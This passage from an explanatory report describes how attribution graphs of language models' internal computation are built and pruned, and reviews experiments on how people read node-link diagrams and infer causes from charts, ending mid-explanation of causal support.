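# How graph visualizations shape researchers' beliefs about what AI models compute

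## How a graph of a model's computation is made

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often publish their findings as node-link diagrams, in which dots or boxes stand for items and lines or arrows stand for the relations between them. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic presented one such diagram, the attribution graph. Its nodes stand for pieces of a language model's internal activity on a single prompt, and its arrows stand for the effect of one piece on another. A reader can follow the arrows from the words of the prompt to the word the model produced, and will usually come away with a causal story about which internal steps led to the answer and in what order.

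It is hard to discuss whether an interpretation of a graph is true, or whether readers believe it more firmly than the evidence allows, without knowing what happens to the data before anyone sees a picture. A published diagram with a handful of boxes may have been reduced from a graph with millions of connections, and people chose what to keep at several stages of that reduction.

### What the model computes

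Today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". The Dallas prompt has since become the standard demonstration of the method.

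The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, which researchers call the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds its results to these lists. Attention layers move information between positions, so a result computed at "Dallas" can reach the final "is". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into scores, called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

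Most neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore work with features, which tend to respond to one recognisable thing. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers that make up that activity. One feature may respond to mentions of Texas, another to places in a text where the name of a capital city should follow. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and then write a label, by hand or with the help of another language model. These labels may not be accurate.

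A graph shows which features contributed to an output and what made each of those features active. A list of active features is not enough to explain an answer. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out that many active features have no bearing on the output, and that a model's behaviour often depends on features in many layers at once. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller organisations, add that mechanisms inside models are hard to guess in advance, so researchers want to look at the data with few assumptions before they design a targeted experiment. On this view, a graph is a source of hypotheses about one prompt. They compare it to an "execution trace", a record of a single run rather than a general algorithm.

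### A stand-in for the model

MLP layers make it hard to draw arrows between features. A feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly to its input, for example by outputting zero below some threshold, so no single number describes the effect of one feature on a later one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoided this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* by using transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates the input-output behaviour of an MLP layer, using a much larger set of units of which only a few are active at any moment. These units serve as the features. Each has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output when active.

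A transcoder is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the layer's true output, plus a penalty that grows with the amount of feature activity. Having fewer active features makes the graph easier to read, but usually makes the transcoder imitate the layer less accurately. In *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the Claude results, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

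The two main designs are the per-layer transcoder (PLT), which imitates one layer, and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen and colleagues prefer. A CLT feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that if a model keeps a concept active through many layers, a set of PLTs tends to find a separate version of the feature at each layer, so the graph contains many near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the PLT graph made entirely of Copenhagen features, all of which the CLT graph combined into features at layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. A shorter path is easier to follow, but it may leave out steps that the original model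 takes.

Researchers can use a CLT to build a replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP outputs swapped for the CLT's approximations of them. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the two models agree, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, in order to leave out "boring" cases. The replacement built from the largest CLT for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. In the replacement model, small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

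The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt, which produces a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the divisors it uses to rescale its activity, and hold those values fixed. At every layer and position, they also measure the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output, and add it back as a constant. If the true output along some direction is 10 and the transcoder's is 8.5, the constant is 1.5.

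After the correction, the local replacement model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. The correction guarantees this match, so it is no evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Nobody can interpret the added constants, which enter the graph as error nodes with arrows going out but none coming in. The frozen attention patterns have no nodes, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to some tokens more than others.

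### From numbers to arrows

Freezing has a useful consequence. The only bend left in the local replacement model is each feature's own activation threshold, and up to that threshold the influences on a feature simply add up. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t as

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) is a virtual weight. The weight is "virtual" because the original model stores no such number. Researchers compute it by taking what the source feature adds to the residual stream, carrying it forward along every route that the frozen attention patterns allow, and measuring how well the result lines up with the target's encoder vector. For a cross-layer feature the calculation sums over all the layers between source and target to which the feature contributes:

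w(s→t) = Σ over layers ℓ of dec(s,ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · enc(t)

Here dec(s,ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, enc(t) is the target's encoder vector, and J(ℓ→t) is the matrix that maps activity at layer ℓ to the target with all nonlinear parts held fixed. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a feature labeled "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin", receives the following inputs on the Dallas prompt. The last column gives each edge's share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs.

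| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 37% |
| "say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 25% |
| "Dallas" | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.9 | 9% |
| "names of countries" | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 6% |
| Forty minor features | 1.0 each | 0.03 each | 1.2 together | 12% |

The edges add up to 8.5. If the feature's threshold is 2, the feature is active, and the table fully accounts for its activity. Suppose the person drawing the graph removes every edge weaker than 1. Three edges remain, from "Texas", "say a capital" and "Dallas", and they add up to 7.0. The drawing no longer shows the one influence that worked against "Austin" or the part that nobody can explain. It also omits the forty minor features, although together they contributed more than "Dallas" did. A reader of the drawing sees three causes and can't tell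 that there were others.

### Pruning

Real graphs need much heavier pruning, because even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning procedure of Ameisen and colleagues ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect. It discards the signs of the edges, rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1, multiplies the values along each path and adds up the results. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the total is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. In the invented example, "Dallas" has a direct share of 0.10 in "say Austin". If it also supplies half the input to "Texas", the path through "Texas" adds 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.19, and "Dallas" ranks much higher than it would on its direct edge alone.

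The program then keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence left after that step. Ameisen and colleagues set these thresholds by hand to balance keeping important paths against making the graph readable, and they call the thresholds arbitrary. The default settings cut the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold, and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

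That 20% comes from a score called completeness, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or deleted nodes. The researchers calculate the score within the graph, so it does not mean that they removed the pruned parts from the original model and found that 80% of its behaviour remained.

Graphs of the same computation can look very different depending on the threshold. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, with a completeness of 0.87. The default of 0.8 left 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70, and a threshold of 0.7 left 27 nodes, with a completeness of 0.58. The 55-node graph is a small one. After default pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many for anyone to take in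 at once.

### Boxes, labels and a sentence

Researchers simplify such a graph by hand to fit it on a page. They group nodes that seem to play the same part into one named box, called a supernode. In another acronym prompt, about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so the team merged them. The grouping depends on the claim the researchers want to illustrate. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, and they describe the process as somewhat subjective.

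Other groups still have people derive the final circuit, which is the subset of parts and connections to which they attribute the behaviour. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images as well as text. Its procedure deletes edges below a small cut-off, and human experts then derive the circuit.

For the Dallas prompt, the finished diagram shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", "capital" leading to "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" leading to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues write that the graph indicates multi-hop reasoning in the *replacement* model. From the case as a whole, they conclude that Claude itself "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally", alongside a shortcut that goes more directly from Dallas to Austin. The diagram alone cannot support that conclusion about Claude, because it shows the replacement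 model's computation.

Researchers test a graph with perturbation experiments, in which they alter a feature inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed, which matched the graph's arrows. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

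Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model from Google. Before the intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. After they multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. This is good evidence that the features can steer the answer, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute at their ordinary strength, because the multipliers push their activity far outside its ordinary range.

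### The interface

Researchers who make these graphs work in an interactive viewer, not from the finished diagram. Lindsey and colleagues count the viewer among their most important contributions because they found the raw graph data of little use on its own. In the version that Hanna and colleagues describe, one pane shows the whole pruned graph, with a control for pruning it further. Clicking a node fills a second pane with the nodes that affect it most and those it affects most. A third pane shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens it makes more or less likely, and lets the user label the feature. In the fourth, the user builds a smaller graph by pinning nodes, grouping them and naming the groups. Lindsey and colleagues say that, for a trained user, the key mechanisms can "pop out" in under ten minutes and the overall picture is usually clear within one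 or two hours, before any follow-up experiments.

Ameisen and colleagues released a simplified version of the viewer under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. A library for producing the graphs, circuit-tracer, followed in May 2025, along with a public version on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model features. A visitor types a prompt and gets a graph with its own web address a few seconds later. Language models wrote the labels that appear when the cursor rests on a node. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025, and the joint review later gave a figure of more than 7,000.

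Two announcements of the same tool differ in how much they claim its graphs show. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes graphs that "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. Lin's newsletter, which introduced the tool to Neuronpedia's users, omits the qualifier and tells them "you can see how it arrived at its next token". One newsletter doesn't show what users believe, but many of them will have encountered the graphs through sentences like that one.

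The tools have kept changing. Since January 2026, circuit-tracer has worked with any model in Transformers, a widely used open-source library, if the user writes a short mapping (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna added graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that show attention components as triangles alongside the usual circles for transcoder features (2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The term "attribution graph" may therefore refer to pictures with rather different contents, and readers need to know which kind they are looking at.

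### Three errors a reader can make

Someone who studies the Dallas diagram may simply misread it. They may see an arrow from "Dallas" to "say a capital" that isn't there, or take a missing arrow to mean that there was no influence, when the influence may only have fallen below the cutoff. An experimenter can detect such misreadings by asking questions about the diagram and checking the answers against the graph's data.

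Overconfidence is a different fault, in which a reader is surer than their accuracy justifies. People can answer most of a set of questions correctly and still be overconfident, and people who do badly are not overconfident if they realize it.

The reader may also believe a wrong causal story, even after interpreting every arrow correctly and with suitable caution, because the arrows describe the local replacement model and the story is about the original model. Simplifying the graph can also cause this mistake. If an author drops the weak direct arrow from "Dallas" to "say Austin" to keep the figure clean, a careful reader will conclude that the answer depends entirely on the step through Texas.

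Psychologists measure overconfidence by subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence. *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, a study of how people judge their own answers to puzzles, gives the example of a participant who solves 12 of 18 items (66.7%) with an average confidence of 80%, and so is overconfident by 13.3 percentage points. Similarly, someone who answers ten questions about a graph with an average confidence of 80% and gets six right is overconfident by 20 points. A negative result means underconfidence.

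An average can obscure differences between levels of confidence. Suppose the reader was 100% sure of five answers and 60% sure of the other five, and got three right in each group. The 60% confidence was exactly accurate, so all the overconfidence came from the answers given with certainty. For this reason, researchers also compute a calibration score. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a paper on number sense and probability judgements, defines it as the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, weighted by the number of answers at that level. In the example, the score is (5 × 0.4² + 5 × 0²) / 10, or 0.08, where perfect calibration would give 0.

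Both measures require known correct answers. The graph file provides them for questions about what a diagram contains. Questions about what the original model did can be scored only where someone already knows the true mechanism or has run the perturbation experiment that settles the question. Most prompts meet neither condition, so although a researcher's certainty about a causal explanation is easy to record, it is hard to score.

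## Experiments on how people read node-link diagrams

Graph-drawing researchers have tested how well readers understand node-link diagrams since at least 1995. Their participants were mostly students, and the graphs showed friendships, office contacts or the causes of a car accident. None of the graphs showed the inside of a neural network, so this evidence comes from different displays and different readers than those this report covers. It is mainly about simple misreading, although two studies also asked people how sure they felt.

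### Where the nodes sit

Formally, a graph consists only of its nodes and the connections between them, so moving the nodes in a drawing doesn't change the graph as long as the lines stay attached. But readers interpret the graph differently depending on where the nodes are. McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt (1997), in *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs*, showed each of 80 graduate students three of five arrangements of the same social network. The study examined prominence (how important a person looks), bridging (whether a person links parts of the network that have little other contact) and grouping. The students' perceptions of the network's structure changed with the arrangement.

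The five drawings differed in how far nodes lay from the center. *Effects of Sociogram Drawing Conventions and Edge Crossings in Social Network Visualization* (Huang, Hong and Eades, 2007) reports that the real structure of the network affected the answers as well. So the students were reading the lines, but the placement of the nodes shifted their answers.

A companion experiment by McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt, *Seeing Groups in Graph Layouts* (1996), suggests how strong that pull can be. Sixty-one graduate students who had just finished a course on networks in organizations sorted the nodes of a graph into at most five groups. The graph recorded 93 connections among 26 bank employees, and fieldwork had suggested two groups, each with its own subculture. The first drawing of the graph showed two separate clusters. The second moved one employee, N, into the cluster where N had no connections.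 The third spread the employees over three clusters, with many lines running between them.

Of the students who saw the first drawing, 45% found two groups, compared with 38% for the second drawing and 9% for the third. About half the students who saw the third drawing found three groups. The average time to finish rose from 73 seconds for the first drawing to 101 for the second and 133 for the third.

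The researchers then looked at what predicted whether students put two nodes in the same group. In all three drawings, each extra 100 pixels between the nodes lowered the share of students who grouped them together by 8 to 11 percentage points. Each extra link on the shortest path between them, a distance that doesn't depend on the drawing, lowered it by 28 points in the first drawing and 19 in the second, but made almost no difference in the third. When position and connections disagreed badly enough, people went by position. Moving N also changed how four other employees appeared. They stood out as bridges between the clusters in the first drawing but not in the second, although their connections were the same.

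A diagram's layout may affect how readers judge importance less than how they see groups. Huang and colleagues recruited 27 postgraduates in computer science and showed them a network of 14 office workers, with arrows pointing from each worker to the people they went to for advice. They drew the network in five conventional styles, each once with few line crossings and once with many, and changed the names each time without telling participants that the structure was the same. Both the style and the crossings affected how well people found groups, but had little effect on how well they picked out the three most important workers.

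This doesn't quite contradict the 1997 result, because Huang and colleagues compared whole styles of drawing, and they suspect that the positions of individual nodes still affect how important those nodes seem. Their participants tended to believe that nodes at the top or in the center were more important and that nodes close together belonged to one group. The drawings people liked best were not always the ones they read best, so how much readers like a drawing is a poor guide to how well they understand it.

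Researchers can also choose where to place the nodes in a finished attribution graph. Readers may well take two adjacent supernodes for one stage of the computation even when no arrow joins them, and a box in the middle of the figure may seem more important than its connections justify.

### Reading causes from arrows

The arrows in an attribution graph are much closer in meaning to those in a causal diagram, which show that one thing brings about another, than to the lines in a social network, which often show only that two people talk. Grabinger, Hauser and Mottok (2023), in *On the perception of graph layouts*, tracked the eyes of 29 people, most of them university students, as they studied a causal graph with six nodes and seven arrows. The graph was about car accidents. Weather and traffic, for instance, determined the driving conditions, which affected the car's speed and the chance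 of an accident.

For the main test, the researchers replaced the labels with single letters, using a different set for each layout so that remembering one would not help with the next. Every participant saw three layouts. The arrows ran mostly downward in one and mostly upward in another, and the third was a rough hexagon with no overall direction. After studying a layout for as long as they liked, participants named the direct causes of one node from memory. Then they looked at an altered version and tried to spot five changes.

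When naming causes, people scored an average of 81% with the downward layout, 78% with the upward one and 52% with the hexagon. When spotting changes, they averaged 86%, 83% and 61%. Scores were statistically significantly higher with the downward layout than with the hexagon on both tasks. The downward and upward layouts differed significantly only in memorization time, which was about 39 seconds for the downward layout and 45 for the upward one.

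Which causes participants forgot is more informative than the averages. In the hexagon layout, the node in question had two direct causes, one close to it and one in a different visual cluster. There, 83% of participants named the near cause and only 41% named the far one. The gap was smaller in the other two layouts, at 100% against 72% and 93% against 72%. Eye movements only partly fit this pattern. Participants' eyes mostly followed the arrows, but in the downward layout about 12% of a typical participant's gaze shifts were between neighboring nodes that no arrow connected.

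This experiment tested memory of a tiny graph, and a researcher with the graph on the screen doesn't have to remember it. But people also recall figures from memory after reading a paper. Someone who forgets the cause on the far side of the page will have an incomplete causal story, and probably won't notice.

Other changes to a layout seem to matter less. Bae, Helldin and Riveiro (2017), in *Understanding Indirect Causal Relationships in Node-Link Graphs*, studied how people find root causes and derived effects when causes act through other variables. Analysts can be biased toward evidence at the top of a list, so the researchers tested whether arranging the variables in sequence would matter, and found that it made little difference. The number of connections a variable had, and how strong or certain its links were, may have influenced people.

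Both of those cues could mislead someone reading an attribution graph. The number of arrows at a node depends partly on the type of transcoder and on which features the author merged into supernodes. A reader who follows the ordinary rules for causal diagrams would also count every error node as a root cause, although it only marks a gap in the explanation.

Some of these problems are specific to node-link diagrams, and a different display might avoid them. *Visual Causality* (Vo, Lazarova et al., 2020) compared such diagrams with adjacency matrices, tables with a row and a column for every variable and a mark wherever one variable causes another. In the first study, matrices were better for understanding direct causes, and node-link diagrams were better for causes that act through an intermediate step. In the second, node-link diagrams were more effective for finding both confounders (common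 causes of two other variables) and colliders (common effects of two others), especially when a radial algorithm had arranged the nodes.

This gives some support for drawing arrows for the Dallas prompt, where the main finding is about the intermediate step through Texas. A table would probably work better for the simpler question of what feeds a given feature directly. The interactive viewer already has something close to one, a pane that shows a clicked node's strongest inputs and outputs.

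### Which way an arrow points

Readers need to see the direction of each arrow to follow a chain of causes. *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge Representations* (Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes an early study in which ordinary arrowheads performed poorly in all but very simple graphs, because they overlap around busy nodes. Tapered lines, which are wide at the source and narrow at the target, clearly did better.

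The extended evaluation compared tapered lines with two animated styles, in which dashes moved toward the target, and two static styles made of repeated ">" marks. Twenty-five participants completed 7,500 trials on graphs with 70, 140 or 280 nodes. In each trial, they said whether one could get from a green node to an orange one in exactly one step.

Across styles, average accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 97.4% and average time from 1.3 to 1.6 seconds. Tapered lines were the fastest to read, animated lines produced the fewest errors, and the repeated marks were the slowest and produced the most errors. The accuracy figures slightly overstate how well participants read the diagrams, because the correct answer was "no" in about three-quarters of the trials, so a participant who always said "no" would have scored about 75%.

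Participants also rated how correct they thought their answers were with each style. On a seven-point scale, the median rating was 6 for the tapered and animated lines and 5 for the repeated marks. These ratings roughly followed their actual performance, at least on a task this simple.

Holten and colleagues tested only single steps, but a causal explanation usually needs several. If people read each arrow correctly 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would read a chain of four arrows correctly about 81% of the time. Nobody has shown that errors combine this way, but paths in attribution graphs can have several steps, so even a small error rate per arrow could matter.

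### What the reader already knows

The letters in the eye-tracking study kept people from using what they knew about car accidents. In practice, readers know something about the subject before they look at the picture, and Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested what difference that makes in *Evaluating Effects of Background Stories on Graph Perception*. They gave half of their 70 students a text of 70 to 120 words about the people or things in each graph, and showed the other half the same drawings without the text. The ten graphs in the main experiments had between 13 and 115 nodes. One showed friendships in a karate club that later split in two, and another showed which political books customers had bought together.

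In the first experiment, participants marked the areas of a graph that interested them. Those who had read the story looked for what it mentioned. The story about a wood-processing plant, for example, described multilingual employees who handled communication between language groups. Participants who had read it chose bridges first 26 times, compared with 14 times for the others.

The tasks in the second experiment had right and wrong answers. Participants identified hubs (nodes with many connections), bridges and communities, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

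| Structure | Accuracy with story | Accuracy without | Confidence with story | Confidence without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 80% | 79% | 3.80 | 3.72 |
| Bridges | 61% | 64% | 3.96 | 3.88 |
| Communities | 58% | 33% | 3.61 | 3.33 |

The story significantly changed accuracy only on questions about communities, and it is doubtful how much of that improvement came from reading the graph better. Most of these questions asked how many groups there were, and the number could be inferred from several of the stories. The story about the political books mentioned liberal, neutral and conservative ideologies, and many participants said this led them to conclude that there should be three groups. Three was the correct answer, but the drawing appeared to show two clusters, so these participants got their answer from the text and attributed it to the picture.

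Zhao and colleagues used only true stories. A false story might have given people wrong answers just as easily, and testing that would be more useful to anyone worried about mistaken causal stories.

Participants rated their confidence highest on questions about bridges, which they got right less than two-thirds of the time, and lower on questions about hubs, which they got right about 80% of the time. Only two questions were about bridges, so this pattern could be due to those particular questions. Confidence was rated on a five-point scale, which can't be subtracted from a percentage, so the data show a mismatch between confidence and accuracy but not how overconfident anyone was.

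A third experiment had a similar result. Participants studied the ten graphs and then tried to recognize them in blurred and sometimes mirrored form, mixed with similar-looking fakes. Those who had read the stories were right 76% of the time, against 70% for the rest. Their average confidence was higher on all ten graphs, including two on which they did worse. On one of these two, the school class, they scored 64% against 70%, with an average confidence of 3.57 against 3.44. The lower accuracy was not statistically significant on either graph, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the differences in confidence. Still, knowing the story seems to have made people more confident whether or not it helped them recognize the graph.

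### How large is too large

Nobody has established the number of nodes and edges at which people stop being able to read a graph. Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the limits of complexity*, searched 152 experiments for this limit and found that researchers had rarely tested it directly. Three-quarters of the experiments used graphs with no more than 100 nodes and 200 edges. The rest tested interactive techniques that put only a small part of the graph on the screen at a time. Experimenters seem to have kept to sizes they assumed were workable.

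Researchers have theoretical reasons to expect a limit. Psychologists commonly put working memory capacity at about seven items, and one model of cognitive load predicts that performance drops in sudden steps as a graph becomes more demanding. Yoghourdjian and colleagues find the model compelling but note that nobody has fully validated it.

The experiments described above suggest that crowding matters at least as much as the number of nodes. In Holten and colleagues' study, increasing the graph from 70 nodes to 280 raised the average time only from 1.36 to 1.58 seconds, although participants also made significantly more errors on the largest graphs. But in the background-story study, participants found it hard to pick out the hubs in a graph of a school class with just 48 nodes and 179 edges, because more than ten hubs sat together in a dense central area. The studies used different tasks,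 so this isn't a clean comparison. We also couldn't infer much about the limit for understanding a mechanism from a limit for judging one connection.

Pruned attribution graphs are far outside the tested range, mostly because they have so many edges. A small one, like the 55-node acronym graph, has a typical number of nodes for these experiments. But many pruned graphs have tens of thousands of edges, at least fifty times the 200 that most experiments stayed below. Even the 280-node graphs in the arrow study had at most 560 edges, since each node sent out only one or two.

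A finished diagram with a handful of supernodes is well within the range, and people can probably read one accurately if the author lays it out sensibly. That accuracy covers only what is in the figure, and the experiments are much weaker evidence of how well anyone reads the graph the author made it from.

### Researchers at the viewer

The effects of position showed up in people with relevant training. The participants in Huang and colleagues' study were all postgraduates in computer science who had worked with node-link diagrams, and six of them were doing research on graph drawing. Interpretability researchers know more about their graphs than these students knew about theirs, and they have better tools, but the findings may still apply to them.

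Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy for hubs, bridges or communities between their 40 computer science students and the 30 from other fields. But when the students explored the school class freely, the computer scientists selected 89 hubs in total and the others 32, a much larger difference than the group sizes would explain, because training had taught the computer scientists what to look for. Interpretability researchers may likewise look first for the kinds of structure they have found before, although nobody has tested this, and general skill with graphs is different from knowledge of how language models work.

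The error rates from these experiments don't apply directly to the attribution graph viewer. Students had between a second and a couple of minutes for most tasks and worked from still or minimally interactive pictures, while a user of the viewer may spend an hour or two on one prompt. Clicking on a node should prevent most mistakes about where its arrows go or which way they point. Users still have to decide which nodes to click on, though, and in the experiments both position and prior knowledge affected where people looked. Readers of a static figure in a paper are less protected from mistakes, because the author has already chosen which nodes to examine.

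Of these results, the one about background stories probably applies most directly, because a prompt is a kind of background story. Anyone who opens the Dallas graph already knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital, so they know what a sensible two-step solution would look like before reading the graph. This knowledge will help them find the two steps if the model does work that way, but they may find the same steps, and feel just as sure of them, even if the model gets to "Austin" by some other route.

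## Experiments on whether pictures make people infer causes or feel sure

People can read a diagram correctly and still conclude too much from it. They may see two things rise together in a chart and decide that one causes the other, or believe an explanation more firmly because it came with a picture. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on students and paid online participants, using statistical charts, brain scans and drawings of machines. No participant interpreted a graph of a neural network.

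### Different charts of the same data

Students who eat breakfast more often tend to have higher grades. This doesn't show that eating breakfast raises grades, because organized students may be more likely both to eat breakfast and to study. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) investigated whether some kinds of chart make people more likely to infer a cause from a correlation like this one.

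In their first experiment, 136 online participants each saw four pairs of variables, some plausible as cause and effect and some absurd: smoking and lung cancer, breakfast and grades, spending on sports events and fitness, and use of Internet Explorer and homicide. Each participant saw one pair as a chart with two bars, one as a line graph, one as a scatter plot and one as a short text giving the same two averages as the bars. The researchers used the same 100 data points every time and changed only the labels. Participants wrote down what they concluded, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement that the two things went together and another that changing one would change the other.

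Agreement with the causal statement averaged 77 for the bars, 71 for the text, 68 for the line graph and 67 for the scatter plot. The format affected agreement much less than the prior plausibility of the causal link did. In the written answers, 39% of participants drew a causal conclusion from the text, 34% from the bars, 21% from the scatter plot and 18% from the line graph. So people can wrongly infer a cause without seeing a picture, and in this experiment they did so about twice as often from plain text as from a line graph.

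One participant explained the homicide data by suggesting that using Internet Explorer "creates anger, and anger leads to homicides". The chart contained nothing about anger, so the participant had invented a step to link browser use to homicides. Attribution graphs also have gaps, such as error nodes and frozen attention patterns, which readers could fill with invented steps.

The two-bar chart used different marks from the scatter plot and also condensed the data more, reducing 100 points to two averages. Xiong and colleagues separated these two differences in a second experiment by showing 129 participants bars, lines or dots that summarized the data in 2, 8 or 16 groups. In a third experiment, planned for 62 participants, the charts showed individual values without averaging. Both experiments used letters instead of variable names, so that plausibility couldn't affect the answers.

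| Chart | Agreement with causal statement | Agreement with correlational statement |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: 2 groups | 85 | 92 |
| Second experiment: 8 groups | 83 | 92 |
| Second experiment: 16 groups | 64 | 70 |
| Second experiment: dots | 79 | 88 |
| Second experiment: lines | 78 | 85 |
| Second experiment: bars | 74 | 82 |
| Third experiment: dots | 55 | 60 |
| Third experiment: lines | 52 | 56 |
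| Third experiment: bars | 43 | 48 |

Participants agreed with the causal statement much more when a chart aggregated the data into two groups than when it used 16, especially for lines, where the average rating fell from 94 to 54. The type of mark had a smaller effect, in the opposite direction from what the first experiment might suggest. With equal aggregation, dots seemed the most causal and bars the least. The paper's introduction gives the reverse direction for dots, but the ratings in the two experiments agree with each other.

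These two experiments are weaker evidence about causal inference than they first appear, because whatever raised agreement with the causal statement raised agreement with the correlational one by nearly as much. The gap between the two columns stays between about 4 and 10 points. Condensed charts may simply make a trend look stronger. The first experiment is better evidence that format can lead people to infer a cause from an association, because there the format changed the causal ratings and left the correlational ones almost unchanged, though the effect was small.

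### What people believed beforehand

Prior beliefs influence causal judgments, much as background stories affected what people saw in the network diagrams described earlier. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang, Borland, Peck and colleagues (2024) first showed people 56 pairs of concepts without any data and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much an increase in one would cause an increase in the other. Of the 92 participants whose answers the researchers analyzed, 86 gave the lowest score to ice cream sales and shark attacks, while almost everyone gave alcohol and liver disease a 4 or 5.

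The researchers then recruited 250 new participants, kept 229, and asked them the same questions with a chart above each one. The charts showed made-up data, with the association varied at random from none to almost perfect. Both the chart and the prior belief affected the answers. Going from no association to the strongest raised the causal rating by about 1.3 points for pairs that people had thought unlikely and about 1.0 for pairs they had thought plausible, so people responded somewhat less to the data when they already believed in the link.

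For pairs that people had no strong opinion about, those who saw a chart were more confident in their answers than those who saw none, whatever strength of association the chart showed. For pairs with very high or very low prior ratings, those who saw a chart were less confident. The increase in confidence is harder to justify here because the question was about causes, which no correlation could settle, though some increase is reasonable since even a chart showing no association is evidence. The comparison was between two separate groups of people, and the researchers present it as exploratory.

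Readers of the Dallas graph already expect a step through Texas, just as people asked about alcohol and liver disease already expect a link between the two. If the same pattern holds, the graph will affect their belief less than a graph for an unfamiliar prompt would, and we could infer little from their agreement about how carefully they read it.

### How much should people believe?

Ratings like these can't show whether people believe in a cause too strongly unless someone works out how strongly they ought to believe in it. Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021), in *Causal Support*, used a standard from mathematical psychology for this purpose. Causal support measures how far a set of data favors one causal explanation over another:

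causal support for A over B = log [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] + log [P(A) / P(B)]

The first term compares how probable the data would be under each explanation. The second compares how probable the explanations were before anyone saw the data, and is zero if they were equally probable. Suppose the data are nine times as probable if a treatment works as if it doesn't. An ideal reader who initially thought the treatment equally likely to work or not would then put a 90% probability on it working.

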